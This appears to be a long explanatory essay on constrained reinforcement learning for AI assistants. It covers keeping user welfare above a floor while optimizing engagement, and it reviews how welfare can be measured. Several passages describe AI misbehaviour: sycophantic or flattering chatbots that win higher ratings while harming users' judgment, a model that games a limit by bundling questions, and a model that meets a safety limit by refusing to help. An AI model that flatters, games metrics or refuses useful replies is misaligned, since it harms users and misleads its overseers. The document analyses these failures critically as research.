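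Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every reply below zero, but this is hard to guarantee for everything a model might write, so they limited the average cost instead. They updated the multiplier λ from a moving average of the cost, which reduces the effect of an unusual batch. They also divided the combined update by 1 + λ, so that a high multiplier would shift the balance between the two goals without making the training steps larger.

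The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds, with new responses and labels each time. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. On test prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's helpfulness rating was 364 Elo points higher than the original's, which corresponds to beating it about 89% of the time.

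The result shows that training under a constraint can work on a language model without sacrificing the main objective. But Alpaca-7B started out weak, so it had a lot of room to improve on both measures. An assistant already tuned for engagement may have less room to improve engagement and welfare together.

### A test before release

Dai and colleagues' method checks the constraint on training batches, so a model can meet it there and still break it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a statistical test for this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They set some prompts aside, train on the rest, and then use the scores on the unused prompts to calculate how high the true average cost could plausibly be. If this upper estimate is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution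 Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

For welfare, the test would use a lower bound:

lower bound = Ŵ − t · s/√m

Here Ŵ is the average welfare score in the test, s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of conversations, and t depends on the required confidence. For 90% confidence in a large sample, t is about 1.28. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a new version averages 0.53, with a standard deviation of 1. With 4,000 test conversations, the lower bound is 0.51 and the version passes. With 400, the same average gives a lower bound of 0.47 and the version fails.

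Training also uses a stricter constraint than the final test, with a wider margin for error. A policy could satisfy an ordinary constraint by luck during training, because policies are checked against the same data repeatedly.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with the smallest, allowing a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model in each, and no returned model was unsafe. A method that failed one time in ten would return no unsafe models in only about 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the guarantee. Every candidate passed its test, so the safe results came from the stricter training constraint rather than from the test rejecting unsafe models. In another experiment, which tried five limits once each, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest.

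GPT-4 then compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's reply more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. By these ratings, the added caution didn't make the model less helpful.

However, the guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the part of the loss that separates safe from unsafe responses, so their threshold of zero doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between the two. The test can establish that a model's average score is below zero, but this doesn't show that its replies are harmless.

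### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticize both the cost model and the Lagrangian method of Safe RLHF. They argue that comparisons between responses can outweigh the safety labels when the cost model is trained. Five responses to a prompt have 5 labels but form 10 pairs, and when two harmless responses are compared, training raises the cost score of the slightly less safe one. They construct a case with five responses in which a harmless one gets an unsafe score. They also found that the cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it rated a reply unsafe when the reply told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. A welfare model could make the opposite mistake and give high scores to any reply that mentions friends, sleep or therapy.

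One cost model learned from 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, not from comparisons between responses. This approach seems well suited to welfare, since researchers can ask people directly in a survey whether they are better or worse off.

Their objection to the Lagrangian method is that it requires continual adjustment of the multiplier and guarantees the constraint only on average over the course of training, as in the cycle of warm and flattering rounds. They replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only when the constraint is broken. In terms of welfare, the objective becomes:

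maximize G(π) − λ · max( τ − W(π), 0 )

In the three-style example with λ fixed at 1, always flattering scores 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3, always being warm scores 1.4, and the 87.5% mix scores 1.475, the highest possible. With λ at 0.5, always flattering scores highest, at 1.65. A fixed weight gives the right answer if it is above 0.75 and the wrong one if it is below. The company doesn't need to know this threshold exactly, but it does need a weight that is certain to be above it.

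Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the best policy breaks the constraint by no more than ε. With R at 2 and ε at 0.05, λ would have to be at least 40, more than 50 times what the example requires. A weight that large could make training unstable, because the penalty would far outweigh engagement in any batch that fell slightly short of the constraint, then disappear in the next batch that met it. Their experiments used a moderate weight, for which the theorem allows a larger violation. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty limits only average harm across prompts and replies.

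People compared the new model's replies with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model's reply more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455, and more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. But Pandit and colleagues had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison can't show whether a fixed penalty works better than an adjustable multiplier. Their evidence against the old cost model is stronger than their evidence against the Lagrangian method.

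### Constrained training since 2026

A practical problem arises when the two signals vary by different amounts. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write several replies to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

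The obvious way to add a constraint is to calculate g + λw for each reply, where g is engagement and w is welfare, and then divide by the standard deviation of that combined score within the group. If engagement has a standard deviation of 1 within a group and welfare has one of 0.1, setting λ to 1 is meant to weight them equally, but welfare has only about a tenth of the influence. Changing λ also changes the standard deviation of the combined score, which changes the effective weight of everything else. Kuaishou had a similar problem when watch time dominated rarer signals such as shares.

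Girgis and colleagues instead standardize the signals separately before combining them. They tested this on grade-school math problems, rewarding Qwen2.5 models for short answers under the constraint that the answers be correct and properly formatted. The table shows the share of correct answers. PPO, in the last column, is an older algorithm that trains an additional model to estimate future rewards.

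| Model size | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardized separately | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

When the engagement and welfare signals are standardized separately, each is measured in units of its own variation, so the multiplier no longer shows how much engagement is given up per unit of welfare. The company would have to measure that trade-off by comparing trained versions of the assistant.

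Girgis and colleagues also trained a model to plan driving routes. It scored 0.61 on ordinary scenes when any serious violation cut the reward to zero, compared with 0.77 when constraints were enforced with multipliers. If most attempts get zero reward, the model gets no information about which came closer to being acceptable. Google's recommender did well with a similar cut-off for satisfaction, but most of its survey ratings were high, so it probably had plenty of acceptable videos to choose from.

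Other recent work applies constraints to quantities related to engagement. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a model's responses across all prompts, so the model can still write more on hard problems. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) limits the average number of clarifying questions a coding assistant asks per task. It counts questions instead of messages because the model could get around a limit on messages by putting several questions into one. Constraints like these could protect users' time from an assistant trained to prolong conversations, without surveying them. But they cover only the ways of wasting time that the company has thought of.

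Researchers have also tried constraints that don't rely on averages. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the chance of harm instead of its average amount, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) imposes a constraint on every training example. In a test with a Llama 2 model, the per-example constraints made unsafe responses in the training data less likely, but the effect did not carry over to new examples. The paper also found that adding a squared penalty for violations made training less sensitive to the multiplier's step size.

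### From single replies to months of use

Nearly all of these experiments scored a reply, a math answer or a planned route as soon as the model had produced it. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as one of their method's limitations. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) limits the total cost over a whole customer-service conversation, but engagement and welfare would have to be measured over months of conversations.

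The discount factor then becomes an ethical choice as well as a technical one. Suppose each night's reassurance gives the man 0.1 units of welfare, but after 60 nights the problem he has avoided lowers his welfare by 10. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the total is +0.98 and the assistant satisfies a floor of zero. With a factor of 0.99, the same behavior totals −0.94 and violates the constraint. Lower factors are common in training because distant outcomes are noisy, but in a welfare constraint they can amount to ignoring the harm.

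The company must also work out which replies to credit or blame for an outcome weeks later. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain scores each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter. A harder option is to train a model that predicts the outcome from an unfinished conversation. If its forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after a reply, that reply gets a credit of 0.1. Over the whole conversation, the credits add up to the total change in the forecast. The hardest option compares entire histories by their results, such as how much people regret them. Liu and colleagues' method uses comparisons of this kind without a reward model, but in this setting each comparison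 could require months of use by two people.

Slow feedback affects the multiplier too. If the company surveys people four weeks after they use a new version, it can correct λ with real answers at most 13 times a year. A training run can involve thousands of updates, and in Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment, one multiplier rose sharply after about 2,500. Most updates would therefore have to rely on predicted welfare. Surveys would correct the predictions between versions, similar to how Dai and colleagues collected new labels before each round. Small surveys would not help much, because with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the margin by which warm replies exceed the floor in the example.

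A model can also nearly always meet a safety limit by refusing to answer. But refusing to discuss the girlfriend's messages wouldn't necessarily help the man, and a welfare floor above zero requires replies that do.

Finally, Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee depends on people sending the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test. But training for engagement is meant to change how people use the product. If the new version brings the man back every night, conversations like his will make up a growing share of its traffic, and a test on last month's prompts will underrepresent them. The company would have to repeat the test on conversations people have with the new version, and keep some users on the old version for comparison.

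## When does a constraint do more than a weighted sum?

The Lagrangian method enforces a welfare constraint by finding the right weight on welfare. A company could instead pick a weight itself and train the assistant to maximize engagement plus that weight times welfare. The two approaches can produce very different assistants in practice, although in theory the company would lose very little by picking the weight itself.

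### Policies with two scores

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action earns a vector of rewards, one per objective. An assistant policy's value is the pair (G, W) of expected engagement and expected welfare. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that such pairs have only a partial order, because one policy can be better on engagement but worse on welfare than another. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

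The table repeats the three reply styles from the constrained-training example and adds a fourth, again with invented numbers.

| Style | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Warm | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Playful | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Flattering | 2.0 | −0.2 |

None of the four styles dominates another. To choose among them, the company needs a scalarization function, a rule that turns G and W into a single number. The most common rule is linear, G + λW, where λ is a fixed weight. No value of λ selects the playful style, because it beats the warm style only if λ is below 0.6 and the flattering style only if λ is above about 0.82. But if the company had to use a single style and set a welfare floor of 0.3, it would choose the playful one, because the flattering style falls below that floor and the other two have less engagement.

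Mixing styles removes this difficulty. An assistant that was warm 69% of the time and flattering the rest would match the playful style's welfare with slightly more engagement, 1.59 instead of 1.55. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, if a set contains a best policy for every weight, mixtures of its policies cover the whole front.

But mixing isn't always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. A language model already picks its words partly at random, but deciding at random whether to flatter someone is harder to defend. How the company mixes also matters. The solution to the earlier example, with a floor of 0.5, was 87.5% warm and 12.5% flattering replies. The company could pick a style at random for each reply, or it could permanently assign each user one style. Average welfare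 would be 0.5 either way, but with permanent assignment one user in eight would get only flattery.

### The duality result

Suppose the company can mix policies freely and at least one policy clears the floor τ with room to spare. Then:

max { G(π) : W(π) ≥ τ } = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ G(π) + λ(W(π) − τ) ]

The left side is the highest engagement possible under the constraint. The right side is the lowest of the best combined scores for each λ. Let λ* be the multiplier that gives this minimum, and let π* be a policy that solves the constrained problem. Because π* meets the floor, its combined score at λ* is at least G(π*). By the equation, no policy has a combined score above G(π*) at λ*. So π* has the highest combined score at λ*, and therefore also maximizes the weighted sum G + λ*W.

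Conversely, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum also solves a constrained problem. If a policy maximizes G + λW and has welfare w₀, no other policy can have more engagement and at least as much welfare, because that policy would have a higher sum. The first policy therefore solves the constrained problem with a floor of w₀. A company that picks a weight also implicitly picks a floor, though it may not know which one until it has trained the model.

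Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every solution to the constrained problem maximizes the weighted sum at λ*. But other policies may maximize it too, and some of those may break the constraint.

### A weight that can't select the mix

With the original three styles, each weight leads to the following policy:

| Weight on welfare | Best policy | Engagement | Welfare |
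|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Always flattering | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Exactly 0.75 | Any mix of flattering and warm | 1.4 to 2.0 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Between 0.75 and 2 | Always warm | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Above 2 | Always concise | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The assistant always flatters at a welfare weight of 0.74 and never flatters at any weight from 0.76 to 1.9. At 0.75, the mix that solves the constrained problem scores the same as every other mix of the two styles, including pure flattery, so the weighted sum does not favor it. The welfare floor is much easier to adjust, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 only moves the share of warm replies from 87.5% to 88.75%.

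Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same problem in a simple monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. If the reward is 1 for each step at the base and less than 1 at either site, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If the reward at one site is higher than at the base and the other site, the agent stays at that site permanently. If the reward is the same at all three, every policy gets the same total reward.

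They solve this by continuing to adjust the weights after training. They train a policy that takes the current weights as an input, and during use, each weight rises whenever the agent has spent too little time at the corresponding site. They prove that the agent's long-run averages satisfy the constraints and come close to the best possible result. An assistant built this way would alternate between being warmer, when measured welfare fell below the required level, and more flattering, when welfare exceeded it. The company would need to keep collecting welfare data.

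The KL penalty makes the jump at 0.75 less abrupt. With that penalty, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the average cost falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. In terms of welfare:

dW/dλ = Var(w) / β

Var(w) is the variance in welfare among the model's replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and β is the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, moving the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 in the earlier example raises welfare from 0.21 to 0.24, instead of from −0.2 to 0.6. The multiplier found there, about 0.95, would also work as a fixed weight, but the company would have to find it first, and it would change with β and the reference policy.

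### Fronts that one network can't fill in

The duality result assumes that the company can choose any policy, including any mixture of policies. But a single network can represent only some policies, and averaging two networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behavior. So the front available to one network may bend inward, as it did around the playful style.

*Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example of such a front. The problem is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, for x between 0 and π/2, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. No weight c gives this solution when we minimize the weighted sum cos x + c · sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0, lower than the limit requires,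 and cos x has its worst possible value.

Ordinary Lagrangian training also fails on this problem, because it optimizes a weighted sum at each step. Ramirez and colleagues solved it by making the multiplier depend on both the current violation and the accumulated total. A constraint can therefore describe a solution that no choice of weight would produce, but the company may need a better algorithm to reach it.

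Nobody appears to have measured the Pareto front between engagement and welfare for a real assistant, so it is hard to say how often this would matter. A large model can probably learn to vary its style from one reply to the next. A company could also run two models and divide conversations between them.

### Changing units and changing users

If the company stops counting messages and starts counting minutes, it needs a new weight on welfare, but the floor can stay the same.

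Girgis and colleagues standardized each reward within a group of replies. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) note in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* that training with this method need not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. Suppose welfare has a standard deviation of 0.4 among replies to the man's question about his girlfriend and 0.01 among replies to a request for a recipe, while engagement varies equally in both. A unit of welfare then counts 40 times as much in the recipe replies as in the replies about his girlfriend, whatever weight the company has announced.

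Finding a weight by trial and error can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, with 84% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In another task, finding one took seven full training runs. If each training run for an assistant also required weeks of welfare surveys, seven runs could take most of a year.

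A well-chosen weight can stop protecting welfare when the users change. With a weight of 1, the company in the example gets a warm assistant, because warm replies score 2.0 and flattering ones 1.8. Suppose new users like flattery more, and engagement from flattering replies rises from 2.0 to 2.3. Flattering replies now score 2.1, so the next training run produces an assistant that always flatters, and average welfare falls to −0.2. With a floor of 0.5 on average welfare, the mix would stay at 87.5% warm replies, and the multiplier would rise from 0.75 to 1.125.

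### Putting welfare first

A company could also rank its objectives instead of weighting them. Under a lexicographic order, it would choose the policy with the highest welfare and use engagement only to break ties. In the example, it would always choose concise replies. Exact ties almost never happen with real measurements, so engagement would hardly ever affect the choice.

A more practical version treats all welfare at or above a floor as equally good, then maximizes engagement among the policies that meet the floor. This gives the same result as the constraint whenever some policy meets the floor. If none does, the constrained problem has no solution, but this ranking still selects the policy with the highest welfare. With a floor of 0.9, for example, it would select concise replies.

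Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. A score that ranked every pair of welfare and engagement with welfare first would need a range of scores for each level of welfare, running from low to high engagement, and these ranges couldn't overlap. Each range would contain a fraction that no other range contained. But a continuous welfare scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

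This matters less for a company choosing among a few versions of an assistant. Any weight above 2 ranks the three styles in order of welfare. Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments, which seem stronger. They expect people to get the objectives wrong at first and to change their priorities later. A system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly, and after a bad outcome, reviewers can see which trade-off led to it. A company that kept only the combined score couldn't tell whether it had risen because users were better off or because they were using the assistant more.

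### Choosing the trade-off after training

The direct way to offer several trade-offs is to train a separate model for each weight. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, make this cheaper with multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO, which trains on pairs of replies without reinforcement learning. For engagement and welfare, it would need pairs in which one reply is labeled as more engaging, plus a model that scores welfare. With a weight of w on welfare and 1 − w on engagement, the loss for each pair is:

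−log σ( [ β · Δlog(π/π₀) − w · Δwelfare ] / (1 − w) )

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Δ is the more engaging reply's value minus the other reply's value. If the more engaging reply is worse for the user, Δwelfare is negative, so the loss is already lower and training pushes less toward that reply.

In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of multi-objective reinforcement learning, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for the latter. The tests relied on automatic evaluators and didn't include longer conversations. A company could use MODPO to train, say, six versions with different weights, test them all on users, and release the most engaging one that met the user-welfare floor.

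Rewarded soups need only one training run per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from the same model, train one copy for each reward and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_engagement + λ · θ_welfare

Changing λ gives a new trade-off without further training. This works because copies trained from a shared starting point usually stay similar enough that their average performs well, which the researchers checked by experiment. On summarization, they compared the soups with models trained on weighted rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, nearly matching the method that needs more training.

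To make such a soup, however, the company would have to train one copy for engagement alone, and anyone who could change λ could release something close to that copy. The soup also uses the same blend for every prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) instead chooses the blend according to the prompt and the user's preferences, so an assistant could give welfare more weight in a conversation about a relationship than in one about a spreadsheet.

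Karouzos and Aletras's method, LambdaMix, trains the components together. For each objective, it adds a small set of parameters, called an adapter, to a frozen model. A setting that keeps changing during training determines both how the adapters blend and how much each reward counts. The researchers compared LambdaMix with other adjustable methods at 11 settings. The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, next to those for a method that describes the desired priorities in the prompt.

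| Measure | LambdaMix | Priorities in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered by the front (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Range of helpfulness scores | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Settings that no other setting dominates | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Times a score fell when its weight rose | 1 | 5 |

LambdaMix also covered more area than merged models, including soups, on all four models tested, though a method that routes between adapters did better on one of them. The last row matters most for a welfare floor, because a company that raised the weight on welfare to fix a shortfall would need to know that welfare would rise. Learned models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results don't show whether people would notice the difference.

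Unlike these methods, which all start from a weight, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) starts from a limit on average cost. It leaves the language model unchanged. The developer collects several replies to each of a small set of prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and searches for the multiplier that brings the expected average cost to the limit. After release, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and the system shows the one with the best combined score.

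On Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, the calibrated multiplier met the limit, while smaller multipliers broke it and larger ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF, which changes the model itself, still achieved the best balance. Changing the multiplier made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the replies. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it may have been judging overall quality. A company that used a similar judge for engagement and welfare might not see the trade-off between them.

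With LARA, a company could recalibrate the multiplier when its users changed, without retraining the assistant. But it would have to generate several replies for each one it showed, and the calibration prompts would have to resemble what users currently ask. The guarantee covers only methods that choose among complete replies, not those that steer the model word by word.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses constrained optimization, here to approximate the front from existing preference data without asking users for weights.

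Some of these methods would let users set the trade-off. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to state weights in advance, so showing users two sample replies might work better than giving them a slider. But a user who wants reassurance at midnight may choose differently the next morning, so a company could let users adjust the assistant only within settings that meet the welfare minimum.

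### An exchange rate or a floor

A company that fixes a weight commits to an exchange rate between welfare and engagement. If the weight on welfare is 0.75, the company accepts a welfare loss of 0.4 units for any engagement gain above 0.3, however badly off users already are. If the company sets a welfare floor instead, no gain in engagement can justify going below it, but welfare above the floor counts for nothing. The company also agrees to give up as much engagement as it takes to meet the floor.

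Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated welfare floor makes a company easier to hold to account. Outsiders can check whether the assistant meets the floor, and lowering it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. The argument depends on the company publishing both the floor and how it measures welfare, since it could relax the requirement just as effectively by switching to a survey that is easier to score well on.

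It also matters which objective has a required minimum. Zuckerberg refused to launch safeguards that materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", which in effect set the minimum for engagement instead of user welfare.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend weights for soft preferences and for proxies without a clear threshold. Welfare may or may not have a clear threshold, depending on how it is measured. "No worse off than without the product" is a natural floor, but 3.8 on a five-point satisfaction scale is not, and a strict cut-off there would treat the difference between 3.79 and 3.81 as important.

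A company can also use both by maximizing G + μW subject to W ≥ τ, where μ is a fixed weight. With μ at 1 and the floor at 0.5, the original users get an assistant that is always warm, with welfare of 0.6 instead of the minimum 0.5. When the new users who prefer flattery arrive, the weight alone would produce constant flattery, but the floor keeps 87.5% of replies warm.

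## Can user welfare be measured well enough to constrain on?

A welfare floor can protect users only if the company can tell when their welfare falls below it. The company can use five kinds of instrument to measure this. The cheap ones cover many conversations and give quick results, but they mostly record how people feel about the assistant. The expensive ones come closer to measuring how people's lives are going, but they reach fewer people and take weeks.

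| Instrument | What it captures | Delay | Coverage | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and ratings | Whether a reply pleased the user | Seconds | Very few replies (hearts on about 0.1% at Meta AI) | Favors agreement, praise and goodbyes |
| End-of-chat survey | Mood, feeling heard, perceived usefulness | Minutes | People who answer (about 2% in Google's recommender survey) | Relief and novelty that may fade |
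| Conversation classifier | Signs of distress or dependence in the text | Hours | Potentially every conversation | Misreads text and misses life outside the chat |
| Follow-up on regret or goals | What people did and how they judge it later | Days to weeks | People who opt in | Faulty memory, self-justification, missing answers |
| Validated scale | Loneliness, depression, life satisfaction and so on | Weeks to months | Usually a recruited sample | Responds weakly to any single product |

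A scale is validated if researchers have checked that it gives consistent results and tracks what it is meant to measure. Anderson and colleagues suggest two validated scales for studies of assistants. The PERMA-Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, where "engagement" means absorption in an activity, not use of a product. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. Because these scales cover so much of life, losing a job will usually change the score far more than an assistant does. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add questions about the specific decision or behavior. Asking the man with the nightly question whether he has talked to his girlfriend might reveal a change sooner, but that question doesn't apply to someone who wanted a recipe.

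### Good ratings for bad advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed the actions of some participants and not those of others. The table shows the difference endorsement made, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of endorsement |
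|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 |

Ratings and intended return visits were both higher for the sycophantic version. If a company optimized return visits and used ratings as its welfare measure, the constraint would not bind and its multiplier would stay at zero.

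In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where a large online forum had judged the person in their position to be wrong. The effects on their judgment were larger and did not depend on whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI. The live chats had no independent verdict, so some of those participants may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after the chat, not whether anyone apologized. They included no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

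Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were assigned no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found their sessions more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the study (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had labeled the satisfaction outcome exploratory in advance, so the result needs replication. If it replicates, a company relying on session ratings could choose the sycophantic chatbot even though a later survey would favor the neutral one.

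Early ratings can also be a poor predictor of later ones. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the versions at any stage, so asking "Was this useful?" may produce a steadier measure than asking "Did you enjoy this?"

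### Relief after a conversation

End-of-chat surveys can detect real benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness before and after people talked to an AI companion, an app designed for friendship or romance. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. The companion kept providing relief over a week of use, and people got more relief than they had expected. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes this work, describing the relief as temporary and the other person as a stranger.

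It also cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Their accounts can't establish what would have happened without the app. But if even some of them are right, it helped keep a few people alive, and an average loneliness score would barely reflect that benefit.

A user could also feel relief after each of seven conversations and still be just as lonely at the end of the month. And a good conversation can leave someone feeling worse at first. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had just discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o scored slightly lower on well-being than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. The difference was gone two to three weeks later. A company that used end-of-chat mood surveys to enforce a welfare floor might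 train its assistant to steer people away from discussing their problems.

### Classifying conversations

A classifier can score conversations whether or not the user answers a survey. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, a language model checked for related details, such as whether the user sought support or the assistant used a pet name.

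Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. A random sample of conversations could therefore include very few from the people who most need the protection of a welfare constraint.

Phang and colleagues compared the classifiers with what people said about themselves in a survey with 4,076 responses, but only about 400 respondents also had enough English conversations to analyze. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect emotional use, but someone who calls ChatGPT a friend isn't necessarily worse off. The survey also had a selection problem, because people chose whether to answer and it appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started out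 on phones.

Classifier scores can also depend on engagement. When the researchers classified messages one at a time, one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation, so longer conversations had more chances of a false alarm. They ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. Without that adjustment, a company would measure a drop in welfare whenever conversations got longer, even if users were no worse off.

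### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a randomized trial by the same collaboration. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. They filled in scales for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

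On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less social. But they chose how long to use it, and people who are becoming lonely may use it more.

The random assignment gives better evidence. At equal usage time, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. But the engaging voice group spent more time, averaging 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. If extra time causes harm, holding it constant removes that harm from the comparison. A company optimizing for engagement needs to know the total effect of a new version, including the effect of any extra use it causes.

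### Weeks after the advice

Luettgau and colleagues show the value of a delayed follow-up. They recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. But they were no better off than the hobby group. Their well-being score, which combined ten questionnaires, was 0.02 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This suggests that one conversation about a personal problem has little lasting benefit beyond that of a chat about hobbies. It doesn't show that the advice was worthless, since both groups had talked to GPT-4o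 and there was no group that hadn't.

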